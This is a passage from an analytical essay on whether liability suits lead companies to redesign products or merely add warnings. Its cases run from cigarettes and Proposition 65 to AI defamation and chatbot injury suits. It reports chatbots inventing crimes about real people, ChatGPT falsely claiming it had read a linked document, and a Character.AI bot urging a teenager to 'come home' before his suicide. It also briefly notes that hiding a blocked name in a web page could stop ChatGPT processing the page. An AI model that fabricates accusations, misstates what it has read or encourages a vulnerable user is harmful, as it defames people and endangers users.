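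Viscusi and Michael Moore found that low and moderate liability costs went together with more spending on research and development, presumably because companies were looking for safer designs. When liability costs were very high relative to sales, the relationship reversed, and companies withdrew products or never launched them. Viscusi thinks courts are also biased against novelty. He asked a group of state judges to choose, on behalf of a drug company, between an old drug with a known 1 in 100,000 risk of death and a new one with an estimated risk of 1 in 150,000, though its true risk could have been anywhere from zero to 1 in 50,000. Of the judges, 57% chose the old drug, although they expected it to kill more people. They explained in discussion that a company attracts less blame for a familiar hazard.

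Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that liability can both encourage and discourage innovation in medical devices. When states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, inventors filed fewer device patents, which suggests that fear of malpractice suits had created demand for safer equipment. Such demand would favor products like the pulse oximeter. Their later study examined implants in the 1990s, when patients who had sued the makers of failed jaw and breast implants also sued the large chemical companies that had supplied the materials. DuPont had sold small amounts of Teflon to Vitek, a jaw implant maker that went bankrupt in 1990. DuPont won nearly all of its cases, but defending them cost far more than it had earned from the sales. Suppliers then stopped selling to implant makers in general, and patenting of new implants fell sharply compared with other medical devices, even for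 types of implant that had prompted no lawsuits.

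## Cigarettes, chemical warnings and website accessibility

Carmakers and anaesthetists eventually changed their designs, but companies in three other fields had a cheaper way to respond to the threat of lawsuits. Cigarette makers had a warning on the pack, businesses in California could put up a sign about toxic chemicals, and website owners could buy a software add-on that promised to make their pages usable by disabled people. Some companies in California removed the chemicals instead.

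### Cigarettes

In 1964 an advisory committee to the US Surgeon General concluded that smoking was a serious health hazard. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive advertising, then drew up a rule requiring every cigarette pack and advertisement to disclose that smoking "is dangerous to health and may cause death from cancer and other diseases". Before the FTC enforced the rule, Congress passed the Federal Cigarette Labeling and Advertising Act of 1965, which required a milder warning on packs, "Caution: Cigarette smoking may be hazardous to your health". The act also barred regulators from requiring any other health statement on packs or any health statement in advertisements.

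*Assumption of Risk and the Role of Health Warnings Labels* (2020), a review of once-secret industry records, traces the idea of using warning labels as a defense to the cigarette companies' lawyers, who began planning it within days of the committee's report.

The label first helped the companies with juries. A person who knowingly accepts a danger may recover less money for the resulting injury, or none, and a smoker who had seen the warning every day could hardly deny knowing the danger. The companies also argued that someone who ignored the government's warning would have ignored theirs too, so their failure to warn had not caused the injury. Givelber (2005), in *Pure Smoke*, calls this the industry's basic and highly successful defense for thirty years. At the same time, the companies insisted that nobody had shown that smoking caused disease. According to Daynard and Gottlieb, in *Casting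 blame on the tobacco victim*, the industry had a nearly perfect record against individual smokers from the 1950s to the mid-1990s. That record began before the label did, so aggressive and expensive litigation must explain a good part of it.

In 1969 Congress strengthened the warning's wording to "is dangerous" and banned cigarette advertising on radio and television. It also widened the manufacturers' protection by barring states from imposing any "requirement or prohibition based on smoking and health" on the advertising or promotion of correctly labeled cigarettes.

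The legal value of that clause became clear in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cipollone v. Liggett Group, Inc.* (1992). Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942 and died of lung cancer in 1984. After a four-month trial, a jury found that Liggett had failed to warn her before 1966 and had broken promises about safety in its advertising. The jury awarded her husband $400,000 for the broken promises, but it awarded her estate nothing because it found her 80% responsible for her injuries. An appeals court ordered a new trial on several issues, and the family dropped the case in late 1992 without collecting anything.

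The manufacturers argued that the federal statutes blocked most of the family's claims. (They had been fighting smokers' lawsuits since the 1950s, and this was apparently the first in which they raised the point.) Seven of the nine justices agreed that the 1965 act had not blocked private suits at all. They split over the 1969 act. Three would have let every claim go ahead and two would have barred them all, which left the other four in control. Those four sorted the claims by the duty behind each one:

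| What the smoker alleges | Effect of the 1969 act |
|---|---|
| Later advertising or promotion should have included stronger warnings | Barred |
| Advertising neutralized the warning on the pack | Barred |
| The company was careless in testing or research, apart from its advertising | Allowed |
| The company broke an express promise about safety | Allowed |
| The company lied in its advertising, or hid facts it had to disclose elsewhere | Allowed |
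| Companies conspired to mislead the public | Allowed |
| A demonstrably safer design was available | Allowed, as the companies conceded |

The label was therefore a complete defense against claims that a company should have advertised the danger more clearly, but not against claims that it had lied. In *Altria Group, Inc. v. Good* (2008), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed smokers of "light" cigarettes to sue for deception under a Maine statute. A report by the U.S. Surgeon General describes several individual smokers who have won lawsuits since then.

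The justices in *Cipollone* also disagreed about whether damages work like regulation. The controlling opinion quoted an earlier ruling that called compensation "a potent method of governing conduct and controlling policy". Justice Blackmun replied that the effect is only indirect, because a manufacturer that pays damages does not have to make any particular change.

Givelber cites a leading researcher at Liggett, who said the company had worked on a safer cigarette since 1955, had it ready for market in 1979 and dropped it on the advice of lawyers. The lawyers had reason to worry that a safer cigarette could become evidence for everyone who had smoked the old ones. American courts generally do not let a plaintiff use a later repair as proof of earlier carelessness, but they do admit it to show that a safer design was feasible. Lawyers for R.J. Reynolds concluded that this rule gave the company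 virtually no protection.

Still, Givelber doubts that tort law was the main cause. Cigarette companies behaved in much the same way in Britain and Australia, where they were far less likely to be sued. They also feared that calling one brand safer would make their other brands look deadly and invite regulation. R.J. Reynolds developed Premier, a cigarette that heated tobacco instead of burning it, but smokers did not like it and the American Medical Association led the opposition. Nobody knew how to make burning tobacco safe. The warning label therefore probably did not keep companies from making an inexpensive safety fix, though it removed one reason to keep looking for a costly one.

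### Proposition 65

California voters passed Proposition 65 in 1986. It requires businesses with ten or more employees to warn people before exposing them to any of about 900 chemicals that the state lists as able to cause cancer, birth defects or other reproductive harm. A business doesn't have to give a warning if the exposure is low enough. For a carcinogen, the limit is the amount that would cause no more than one extra cancer in 100,000 people exposed over a lifetime.

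Private citizens and groups do most of the enforcing, and unlike tort plaintiffs they do not have to be victims. A typical case runs as follows:

1. An enforcer, often a small organization that works closely with one law firm, buys a product and has a laboratory test it for a listed chemical such as lead.
2. The enforcer sends a notice of violation to the business, the state attorney general and local prosecutors, with a certificate that a qualified expert has reviewed the evidence.
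3. Prosecutors have 60 days to take up the case. If none does, the enforcer can sue.
4. The business faces a penalty of up to $2,500 a day for each violation. The enforcer keeps a quarter of any penalty and the state takes the rest. The business may also have to pay the enforcer's legal fees, which often come to more than the penalty.
5. Most businesses settle. They pay, and promise either to lower the amount of the chemical or to add a warning. A judge reviews a settlement reached in court, and the attorney general can object to it.

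Warnings spread because the business has to prove that an exposure is below the limit. Proving this takes laboratory tests and expert witnesses, whereas a sign costs little and the law hardly penalizes an unnecessary one. Hotels, apartment blocks and parking garages therefore put up signs without working out whether visitors are in real danger. In 2018 a Los Angeles judge ruled that coffee sellers had to warn customers about acrylamide, which forms when beans roast. The state exempted coffee the following year because the evidence did not show a significant cancer risk. A customer who sees the same sign everywhere can't use it to tell a trace of a chemical from a serious exposure.

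Warning signs are the visible response to Proposition 65, but a company can also remove the chemical, which leaves it with nothing to post. Jennifer Ohayon and colleagues looked for companies that had done this in a study published in February 2025. They conducted 32 interviews with large manufacturers and retailers, according to the Food Packaging Forum's *California’s Proposition 65 influences industry decision making, research shows*. The Spokesman-Review reports that 78% of those interviewed, or about 25 of the 32, said the law had prompted them to reformulate. Newser's *California Warning Labels Have Become a Joke. But They Work* reports that 63% said they had also reformulated products sold outside California. Megan Schwarzman, a co-author, said that companies consistently preferred removing a chemical to posting a warning about it.

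These percentages cannot be generalized to Californian business as a whole. Scientific American notes that the sample included top-earning brands and leading "green" cleaning brands, which have more to lose from a cancer warning than a parking garage does. The companies were describing their own good behavior, and outsiders cannot check their recipes because the companies are anonymous. However, anonymity also meant they had little publicity to gain by exaggerating.

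Measurements of chemicals in people's bodies provide a check that does not rely on companies' claims. In 2024 Kristin Knox and colleagues compared levels of several chemicals before and after California listed them under Proposition 65. Silent Spring Institute's *People’s exposure to toxic chemicals declined in the U.S* reports that exposures fell in California and nationwide, and Knox attributes part of the decline to the law. Companies may have found it simpler to sell one recipe everywhere, which would help explain the national decline. Other possible causes include the federal limits on phthalates (plastic softeners) in toys from 2008 and public alarm over bisphenol A (BPA) in baby bottles. Without a comparable place that the law did not influence, the study cannot determine how much of the decline the law caused.

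*Informing Californians’ Choices and Reducing Chemical Exposures*, published by OEHHA, the state office that maintains the list, cites research that found the strongest shift away from BPA, chloroform, toluene and three phthalates. According to OEHHA, which runs the program and so is not a neutral judge, some businesses reformulated on their own initiative and others only after an enforcement action. Removing a chemical is a real design change, but the replacement may be no better. Many makers replaced BPA with its close relative bisphenol S, which California added to the list in December 2023.

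### Website accessibility

Blind people mostly browse the web with a screen reader, software that reads a page aloud. It fails when a picture has no text description or a button has no label. The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 requires businesses that serve the public to accommodate disabled customers. The act does not mention websites, and courts disagree about when it covers them, but plaintiffs have filed more than 2,000 website suits a year in federal court since 2018. A private plaintiff who wins under the act can get a court order to fix the site and payment of legal fees, but not damages. Some states also allow damages, and California's minimum is $4,000 per violation. Settling is usually cheaper than going to court, even for a business that might win.

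This created a market for overlays. An overlay is a script that a site owner adds to a page, often by pasting in a single line of code. It changes the page in the visitor's browser, for example by enlarging the text or inferring missing labels, without changing the site's own code. An overlay that worked on every page would amount to a design change. Sellers also marketed overlays as protection from lawsuits. One advertisement for accessiBe, which sells an AI-powered overlay called accessWidget, offered "WCAG & ADA Compliance". WCAG, the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, is the technical standard that lawyers on both sides usually cite.

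In January 2025 the FTC announced that accessiBe would pay $1 million to settle allegations that it had misled its customers. According to the FTC, the company's overlay, accessWidget, did not make all customers' sites meet the guidelines, and accessiBe had passed off paid articles and reviews as independent opinions. Because of the settlement, no court tested the allegations. Many disabled users had already rejected the overlay, and *FTC Catches up to #accessiBe* (Roselli, 2025) points to tools and guides that people had produced for blocking it.

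The order, which became final in April 2025, prohibits accessiBe from claiming without evidence that its automated products can make any website compliant. It does not require the company to improve those products, so even a public regulator with a strong case changed the advertising and left the design to the seller.

Buying an overlay also did not reliably protect a company from lawsuits. In 2021 Anthony Murphy, who is blind, sued Eyebobs, an online glasses retailer that was using accessiBe's overlay. Eyebobs settled by agreeing to audits, staff training and repairs to the site itself.

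WebAIM, an accessibility organization based at Utah State University, has scanned the home pages of the million most popular websites every year since 2019. Ott (2026), in *This, Still Not for Everyone*, lists the share with at least one detectable failure to meet the guidelines:

| 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 97.8% | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.8% | 96.3% | 95.9% | 94.8% | 95.9% |

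WebAIM (2025) found an average of 51 accessibility errors per page, down from 56.8 a year earlier. WebAIM's *Tolerating Inaccessibility* (2026) reports that the average had risen to 56.1. Six simple faults, such as faint text, missing image descriptions and empty links, account for 96% of the errors, and developers have known how to fix all six for years.

The scan misses a lot. HTTP Archive (2025), which runs a similar survey, cites a comparison in which every popular automated tool found less than half of the accessibility errors. So a page that passes may still be unusable, and the true failure rate is certainly higher. The trend does look slightly better than the headline for two reasons. First, pages have become much more complicated. Agiledrop's *Web accessibility just got worse, a year into EAA enforcement* (2026) reports that the average home page grew from 1,257 elements to 1,437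 in the latest year, so errors per element fell from 4.1% to 3.9%. WebAIM warns against relying on this ratio because invisible elements dilute it, and a blind customer still runs into more barriers per page. Second, a single error is enough to fail a page, and almost any page has one, so the share of failing pages would not show that a site had cut its errors from 60 to 5.

The survey is also a weak test of the effect of American lawsuits, because it covers the whole world. About 505,000 of the home pages in 2025 were in English. Even 3,000 suits aimed only at those pages would have reached 0.6% of them, far below the level at which punishment seems to deter crime. Shopping sites, which are frequent targets, averaged 71 errors, about 40% more than the typical page, but that may only mean that shops have complicated pages and that plaintiffs choose bad ones. American government (.gov) home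 pages averaged fewer than 20 errors. Federal agencies have had to meet a technical standard since 2001, although government pages also tend to be simpler and have fewer advertisements.

Lawsuits may have gotten many of the sued sites fixed, but this evidence makes it hard to believe that they improved accessibility across the web.

### When companies chose the label

Businesses most often fixed a problem when the fix was cheap and they had to make it only once. A manufacturer that finds a substitute for a phthalate can use it in every later batch, much as a carmaker can fit a safer steering column to every car. A parking garage can't remove the exhaust fumes, so it puts up a sign. Each fault on a website is cheap to fix, but faults return whenever someone redesigns a page or adds an advertisement. Agiledrop reports that WebAIM now suspects that AI-assisted coding is adding to these faults.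 A business that expects to be sued rarely, if ever, has little reason to pay for continuous checking.

Someone also has to be able to tell whether the repair worked. A laboratory can measure the lead in a cup and compare it with a published limit, so an enforcer knows whom to sue and the manufacturer knows when it has done enough. The buyer of an accessibility overlay usually cannot judge how a site sounds through a screen reader, and so has to trust the seller. A bad measurement can be worse than none. Low-tar cigarettes seemed less risky, but according to Givelber, smokers inhaled them more vigorously and apparently got no benefit.

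Whether a label satisfies the law does not fully determine whether companies stop there or make repairs. A Proposition 65 warning fully satisfies the statute, yet many companies still reformulated their products. Businesses also bought website overlays that guaranteed nothing in court. They seem to have believed the advertising and so treated a cheap add-on as a legal defense.

The Californian companies had a different reason. Their warning embarrassed them in front of customers, and they could remove it by bringing the chemical below the limit. Cigarette makers could not remove theirs by making a safer product, because Congress required the same warning on every pack, however dangerous the cigarette. A warning that disappears when the product improves gives the seller a reason to improve it. The usual notice that an AI system can make mistakes is closer to the cigarette label, because it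 stays the same even if the developer halves the system's error rate.

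## Defamation suits over false AI statements

Most AI chatbots carry a notice that their answers may be wrong. Courts differ on how much such a notice protects developers from defamation claims. In May 2025, a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because the company had warned ChatGPT's users about errors. A year later, judges in Munich ordered Google to stop spreading false statements about two publishers, although Google argued that users know they should check AI answers.

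### Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023, Frederick Riehl, who edited a gun-rights website and sat on the board of the Second Amendment Foundation, used ChatGPT to summarize a lawsuit the foundation had just filed against the attorney general of Washington state. He pasted in parts of the complaint and got an accurate summary. He then opened a new conversation and pasted only a link to the complaint. According to OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024), ChatGPT replied that it could not go online or read documents. Riehl entered the link again, and this time ChatGPT described a case about embezzlement from the foundation. When he repeated the request, it named the defendant as Mark Walters, a talk-radio host and old friend of Riehl's who had nothing to do with the case.

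Riehl had a copy of the real complaint. He searched online for the accusation and found nothing, and then the head of the foundation told him it was made up. According to Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl knew within 90 minutes that the story was false. He published nothing about it. The next day both men entered the same prompts and could not reproduce the error. Walters sued that June without first asking OpenAI for a correction.

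Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* reports that the court refused to dismiss the case and did not explain why, so the case proceeded to discovery. In May 2025, Judge Tracie Cason granted summary judgment, which ends a case without a trial when the undisputed facts leave one side unable to win. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) summarizes her three grounds, each sufficient on its own.

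One was that the output had no defamatory meaning. A statement is defamatory only if a reasonable reader would take it as describing actual facts, and Cason applied that test to a reader in Riehl's position. Such a reader knew from experience that ChatGPT sometimes invented things. He had agreed to terms of use that mentioned errors, and a line below the text box warned that ChatGPT "may produce inaccurate information about people, places, or facts". ChatGPT had also told him that it could not open the link. Cason concluded that he would not have believed the accusation "without attempting to verify it", and that Riehl in fact had not believed it. (The evidence was slightly messier than that. Riehl testified that he briefly suspected ChatGPT had found some other lawsuit against Walters.)

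Cason also found no fault. Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent to release a system it knew would make things up. She replied that this standard would be strict liability, not negligence. To prove negligence, Walters needed evidence of what a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have done, and he offered none. As a public figure, he also had to prove actual malice, but nobody at OpenAI had known about the output before Riehl saw it. OpenAI's expert witness, Jules White, testified that the company had "gone to great lengths to reduce hallucination", for example by training its models on human feedback. Walters did not try to rebut this.

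Finally, Walters could not recover damages. He conceded under oath that the output had not harmed him, and he had told friends about the "massive publicity" the lawsuit brought him. Georgia law also ruled out punitive damages because he had never requested a retraction.

### What the Georgia ruling encourages

Cason's reasoning encourages developers to display warnings. AEI, a Washington think tank, published a commentary welcoming this as an incentive for companies to be open about their products' problems. Goldman points out that if such warnings always defeat a claim, there is nothing left to litigate. For the invented company with 1,000 damaging errors a year, a repair paid for itself only if the chance of losing a suit was above 20%. If a court treated a warning as a complete defense, that chance would fall close to zero and the repair would no longer pay for itself.

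The ruling also gives developers a reason to document their work on accuracy. Cason based her finding of reasonable care on both OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors and its warnings, in a passage quoted in Thyagarajan's *US court dismisses defamation case against OpenAI over inaccurate ChatGPT response*. OpenAI's lawyers at Gibson Dunn (2025) likewise credited both for the victory. But White testified about effort, and OpenAI did not have to show how often ChatGPT invented accusations or that the rate had fallen to win. The lack of defamatory meaning was also enough by itself to decide the case, so the accuracy work supported only an additional ground for the ruling.

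Goldman sees another problem with judging care by the industry's usual practice, since OpenAI is large enough to set that practice. Judge Learned Hand addressed a similar problem in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats without working radios. He held that a whole industry can be careless, so following its custom does not prove reasonable care.

A better-prepared plaintiff could have proposed a specific repair. ChatGPT correctly told Riehl that it could not open links, but when he entered the same link again, it claimed to have read the document. White testified that a developer cannot feasibly check the truth of every answer as the system writes it. Making a system without internet access keep refusing to summarize a link is a much narrower task. An expert for Walters could have estimated its cost, but no one raised the issue with the court.

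The case therefore settles little. A ruling by a state trial court does not bind other courts, and this claim was especially unsympathetic because the statement's only reader disbelieved it and it did the plaintiff no harm. Quinn Emanuel's *Defamation in the AI Era* lists harder cases, involving users who don't know about hallucinations, falsehoods that reach millions of people, or companies that ignore repeated complaints.

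Even this hopeless claim was expensive to defend. The case lasted almost two years, and Goldman counted at least six defense lawyers from three firms. Some of the evidence also became public after a legal clinic at New York University asked for the sealed parts of the record. Neither side objected, and the Superior Court of Gwinnett County unsealed them (*Order Unsealing Records*, 2025). Later plaintiffs can therefore learn from the case even though Walters lost.

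### The Munich ruling on AI Overviews

The Munich plaintiffs were a publishing house with 12 imprints and a subsidiary that publishes books and magazines on technology and history. When someone typed the name of the parent company's online shop into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". In January 2026, a search with that word added produced an AI Overview that began with "Yes" and described the shop as known for dubious business practices. According to the overview, the business lured customers into subscription traps and changed its name to avoid detection, and readers should not pay unjustified bills. The system had mixed up the publishers with other companies. The first source for the overview was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers.

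The publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on February 2. They also emailed, and Google replied the same day, saying it could not process complaints sent to that address and referring them to an online form, which they filled in. On February 10 the search still returned much the same accusations, and on February 24 Google asked for more information.

German courts have long been lenient with search engines. Under a 2018 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice, the country's highest civil court, a search company has to act only when someone alerts it to an obvious violation, because it cannot vet the whole web. Google wanted the same treatment for AI Overviews. The regional court refused for three reasons, which it gave in its written judgment of May 28, 2026, cited in German as LG München I (2026):

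- The overview was in Google's own words. It answered the question with a "yes", arranged the material under its own headings and gave advice. Google chose to offer the system and controls its algorithms.
- "Above all", the overview made claims that were in none of the linked pages, such as the connection between the publishers and the dubious companies.
- Victims would otherwise have a gap in their protection. They cannot sue the owners of the linked websites, who never made the false statements. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would have to answer for falsehoods that take some work to detect.

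The judges added that people need search engines to use the internet but do not need AI Overviews. Google argued at the hearing that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence for this.

Google also argued that users can follow the links and know not to trust AI blindly. The court answered that a speaker is liable for a false statement even if further research would expose it. German press law already protects people from false headlines that hurried readers take at face value, and the judges applied the same idea to an overview that reads as a complete answer. They added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to check every link.

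The court found that the overview itself contained no hint that it might be unreliable. A three-dot menu next to it opened a box with information about the source. The screenshots reproduced in LG München I show no accuracy warning either, though they may be cropped. The judges therefore did not have to decide whether a prominent warning would have helped Google. They cited the lack of a warning as a reason users would not check the overview, which could encourage Google to add one. But their main point was that the chance to check a statement does not excuse the speaker, which suggests that a warning would not be enough.

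The parent company won on eight of the ten statements it challenged, and the subsidiary on seven of nine. Google had to show that the damaging factual claims were true, and complaints by unknown customers on review sites did not prove them. The judges classified the phrase "known for dubious business practices" as opinion, which German law protects more strongly than factual claims, but this opinion rested on false facts. They also gave it less weight because an algorithm had produced it and it expressed nobody's conviction.

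Both publishers lost on two points. The first was the claim that they worked with a debt collector. They had not disproved it, and the court considered it too mild to shift the burden of proof to Google. The second was the statement that they sold subscriptions and collected debts in a dubious way, which the court said neither overview contained. This looks like an oversight, since the first screenshot in the judgment ends with a warning about a known scheme that does exactly that.

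Google faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation of the order, and its managers could be detained if it does not pay. Any fine would go to the state. The publishers received no damages because they asked only for a preliminary injunction, but Google must pay 80% of their legal costs. Connor (2026) reported in *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* that Google planned to appeal and that the company said the vast majority of its overviews were accurate.

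Other German courts had been moving in the same direction. PPC Land reports that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that a false AI Overview could unlawfully obstruct a business, but dismissed the case because the overview in question was not false. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* also describes a Hamburg ruling against a statement that a chatbot made up and a ruling from Hamm based on unfair-competition law. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice, which may soon give a more authoritative answer.

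### Did Google repair the system or the sentence?

By the April hearing, the false text had disappeared. Google attributed this to a revision "through machine learning" and argued that an injunction was no longer necessary. The same search now produced overviews that distinguished the publisher from a dubious company mentioned in similar contexts.

Google's revision was probably an output patch. The new text corrected the exact confusion the publishers had complained about, and Google told the court that the revision fulfilled its duty to check the complaint. Alternatively, the publishers or a news site may have posted a correction online that the system then picked up, or Google may have improved how its model separates companies with similar names. That improvement would be a design change and would also reduce mistakes about other companies, but Google offered the court no evidence of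 such a reduction.

The judges doubted that the repair would last, noting that the overviews varied from search to search and that the old accusations could return. Google could have removed the need for an injunction by promising to pay a penalty if they did, which is the usual way to settle such disputes in Germany, but it did not. That promise would have been less risky for a company that had fixed the underlying fault.

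The injunction prohibits only particular statements about two companies, so Google can comply with a narrow fix. The court's reasoning gives Google more reason to change the system's design. The court said that Google could compare an overview with the pages it was based on, without having to contact anyone. If the system did this before displaying the text, it would catch many errors of this type, including the false report of a lawsuit against Wolf River Electric. However, the court did not decide whether Google must check only after a complaint. If so, reviewing the complaints it receives might be enough.

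### What a disclaimer is worth

Part of the difference between the two rulings comes from the facts, and part from the law:

| | Georgia | Munich |
|---|---|---|
| Reader the court had in mind | Someone with Riehl's knowledge | An ordinary, hurried searcher |
| Warnings | Several, one directly below the text box | None in the overview itself |
| Complaint before the suit | None | Letter, email and online form |
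| Did the company have to be at fault? | Yes | No, because the publishers wanted only an order to stop |
| Material to check the output against | None, since the system was offline | The linked web pages |

Fault was irrelevant in Munich, so evidence of Google's precautions could not have prevented the injunction. This gives companies a more direct incentive for accuracy than the Georgia ruling does, but the incentive is weak as long as the consequence is an order to delete a few sentences. A claim for damages in Germany would normally require fault, so the company's precautions would matter again.

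The courts also disagreed about how a user's ability to check an AI's claims affects liability. Cason reasoned that a reasonable user checks an accusation before believing it, so an unchecked accusation does not yet count as a statement of fact. The Munich judges thought that people do not check, and that the speaker is responsible anyway. Wolf River's lost customers suggest that the Munich judges understood ordinary readers better, at least for search results.

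A general notice would not fully protect a victim even if everyone read it. Suppose an AI search tool is right about 19 of every 20 lawsuits it mentions. A reader who takes the notice seriously should still think that any lawsuit the tool reports is 95% likely to be real. Someone about to sign a $150,000 contract with a company that the tool says has been sued would sensibly choose another company. As the tool becomes more accurate, readers have less reason to doubt it, so the notice gives less protection to the people the tool still defames.

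OpenAI supported its argument with earlier rulings in which cautious language had defeated a defamation claim. In several of them, words such as "could" or "we believe" qualified particular claims, so readers could see which claims were uncertain. An AI system could offer similar guidance by marking sentences for which it has found no source, but this would require a design change. A general disclaimer under the text box applies equally to false accusations and well-established facts. Eugene Volokh has compared such a disclaimer to repeating a rumor while saying it may be untrue, which American law has generally not accepted as an excuse.

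### The American cases after Walters

Starbuck complained to Google before he sued, which makes his case stronger than Walters's in one important respect. He alleges that Google's AI portrayed him as a child rapist and serial sexual abuser, tied him to the white supremacist Richard Spencer and offered arguments for executing him. When he sued, Google responded that most of these statements were hallucinations by its earlier chatbot, Bard, and that it had dealt with them in 2023. Starbuck dates the statements to 2025, and Google's logs should show who is right. Google also said that it discloses the problem of hallucinations and works hard to reduce them, and much the same defense succeeded in Georgia.

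His more ambitious theory is that Google deliberately built a bias against him into its models. The evidence came from the chatbot itself. Claims Journal reports that Judge Adams was unwilling to rule out, before discovery, that the AI could "review and understand its own programming". A language model's account of why it was built a certain way is poor evidence, because the model can make that up too. But since the theory has survived so far, Google may have to produce documents about how it trained the models. Those documents could be useful if they also show what Google knew about the models' error rates.

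Shortly after Starbuck sued, Google removed another model, Gemma, from AI Studio, a website where anyone could chat with it. Days earlier, in late October 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn had complained in a letter that Gemma, a small model meant for developers, had invented a rape allegation against her. Google kept Gemma available to programmers and said it had never intended the model to answer factual questions from the public. Starbuck's suit may have made Google more nervous, but the timing suggests that the senator's letter was the main cause.

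In Wolf River Electric's case, unlike Walters's, readers believed the false statements, the company lost business, and it asked for a correction before suing. Its lawyers can also use the argument that persuaded the Munich judges, since some of the pages Google cited never mention the company. If the case reaches a verdict in Minnesota's state courts, it will be a much better test of American law than *Walters*.

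Jeffery Battle's suit against Microsoft shows how a contract can keep such a claim out of court. Battle, a veteran who runs an aerospace education business, sued in 2023 because Bing's AI-assisted search had merged him with Jeffrey Leon Battle, who had pleaded guilty to conspiring to wage war against the United States. The summary described the businessman's career and then, after the word "however", the other man's prison sentence. Microsoft relied on an arbitration clause in its user agreement. The court sent the dispute to arbitration and put the lawsuit on hold, Haynes Boone reports.

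Arbitration is private, usually allows less discovery and creates no precedent, so it removes much of the pressure that a suit can put on a system's design. An arbitration clause can also apply to someone who complains as a bystander. Battle objected to what Bing told other people, but he was also a Microsoft user. Because so many people have accounts with Microsoft or Google, a clause written for customers could cover a large share of the people defamed by those companies' systems.

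### Blocking a name

In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped and displayed an error message when it was about to write certain names. These included Brian Hood, Jonathan Turley, David Mayer, Jonathan Zittrain, David Faber and Guido Scorza.

At least two of these men had complained publicly about false statements. Hood, an Australian mayor, had helped expose a bribery scandal involving a subsidiary of the country's central bank, and ChatGPT described him as one of the culprits. In March 2023, his lawyers gave OpenAI 28 days to correct this or face what would have been the first defamation suit over ChatGPT. Ars Technica later reported that OpenAI filtered out the false statements within that period. Hood never took the case to court. Turley, an American law professor, wrote in April 2023 that ChatGPT had invented a sexual harassment allegation against him and cited a nonexistent newspaper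 article.

The threat of a lawsuit very likely caused the block on Hood's name, but the evidence is weaker for the other names. Zittrain, a Harvard law professor, said he had not asked for a block. OpenAI said that one of its tools had flagged David Mayer's name by mistake, and it soon lifted that block, but it did not explain the others.

These blocks are a clear example of an output patch. Programmers who used OpenAI's models directly could still get answers containing the names, so the filter was part of ChatGPT and did not change the model. The filter also blocked accurate statements. Someone researching the bribery scandal could not ask about Hood's role in exposing it, and ChatGPT could not name other people called Brian Hood either. Users pointed out that hiding a blocked name in a web page might stop ChatGPT from processing the page.

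OpenAI had a technical reason to use such a crude tool. In 2024, the privacy group noyb filed a complaint with Austria's data protection authority because ChatGPT kept getting a public figure's date of birth wrong. According to noyb, OpenAI said it could not correct a single fact inside the model, and could block the wrong date only by blocking everything about the person.

Starbuck's earlier suit, against Meta, involved a similar block. In 2024 he complained that Meta's AI had falsely said he took part in the attack on the US Capitol. He alleged that Meta responded by blocking the chatbot from answering questions about him, but that the false claims resurfaced elsewhere, including in a voice feature. After Starbuck sued in April 2025, Joel Kaplan, a senior Meta executive, apologized publicly and admitted that the company's fix "didn't address the underlying problem".

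The two sides settled four months later. In a joint statement, they said that Meta had made great progress on accuracy and political bias since Starbuck first raised the matter, and that his work as an adviser would help reduce hallucinations further. This is the closest any of these defamation suits has come to an agreed design change. But Meta published no error rates from before or after the settlement, and both sides had an interest in calling it a success.

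## Injury suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent ten months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that offers conversations with AI versions of fictional characters and celebrities. In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, filed the first American suit that blamed an AI company for a death. By December 2026, OpenAI faced 33 coordinated suits in San Francisco from people who blame ChatGPT for suicides, self-harm and delusions.

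These suits should put more pressure on companies to change the design of their systems than defamation suits do. A company can respond to a defamation complaint by deleting a sentence, but it can't remedy a death that way, and the damages may be much larger. The plaintiffs also challenge the design directly.

### Why plaintiffs attack the design

In its last messages to Sewell, a chatbot modeled on a *Game of Thrones* character told him it loved him and urged him to come home to it. A suit over those words alone would probably have failed. American courts have repeatedly dismissed suits that blamed a song, film or game for a suicide or a killing, because the First Amendment protects speech even when someone responds to it by harming themselves or others. According to AEI, "a mountain of case-law precedent" supported Character.AI's use of this argument. Product liability law has a similar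 limit, because courts generally do not treat words and ideas as products. Section 230 might also have been a defense, because users write the names and descriptions of many characters, although the company's model produces the conversation.

A claim over a missing age check avoids most of these problems, because the missing check expresses no idea and no outsider supplied it. Plaintiffs' lawyers had already sued social media companies this way, over features such as recommendation algorithms rather than what users posted. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reported that a California judge had again refused to let Section 230 keep those cases from a jury. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a firm founded in 2021 for such cases, represents Garcia and several of the families suing OpenAI.

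This strategy affects which problems a company has reason to fix. A developer that fears a suit over missing age checks will add them, whether or not its chatbot's answers improve.

### Garcia v. Character Technologies

In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025), a ruling from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She was ruling on a motion to dismiss, so Garcia had not yet had to prove her claims.

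Character Technologies, the developer, argued that its app was a service and therefore outside product liability law. Conway ruled that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about its design, but not for her claims about the "ideas or expressions" in it, such as what the characters said. Garcia's design complaints were that the app did not confirm users' ages, had no proper way to report problems, gave users no way to exclude indecent content, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering. Conway relied partly on a Florida case in which a man hit by a Lyft driver blamed the Lyft app for distracting the driver. The court in that case had treated the app as a product because the ideas in it had nothing to do with the crash.

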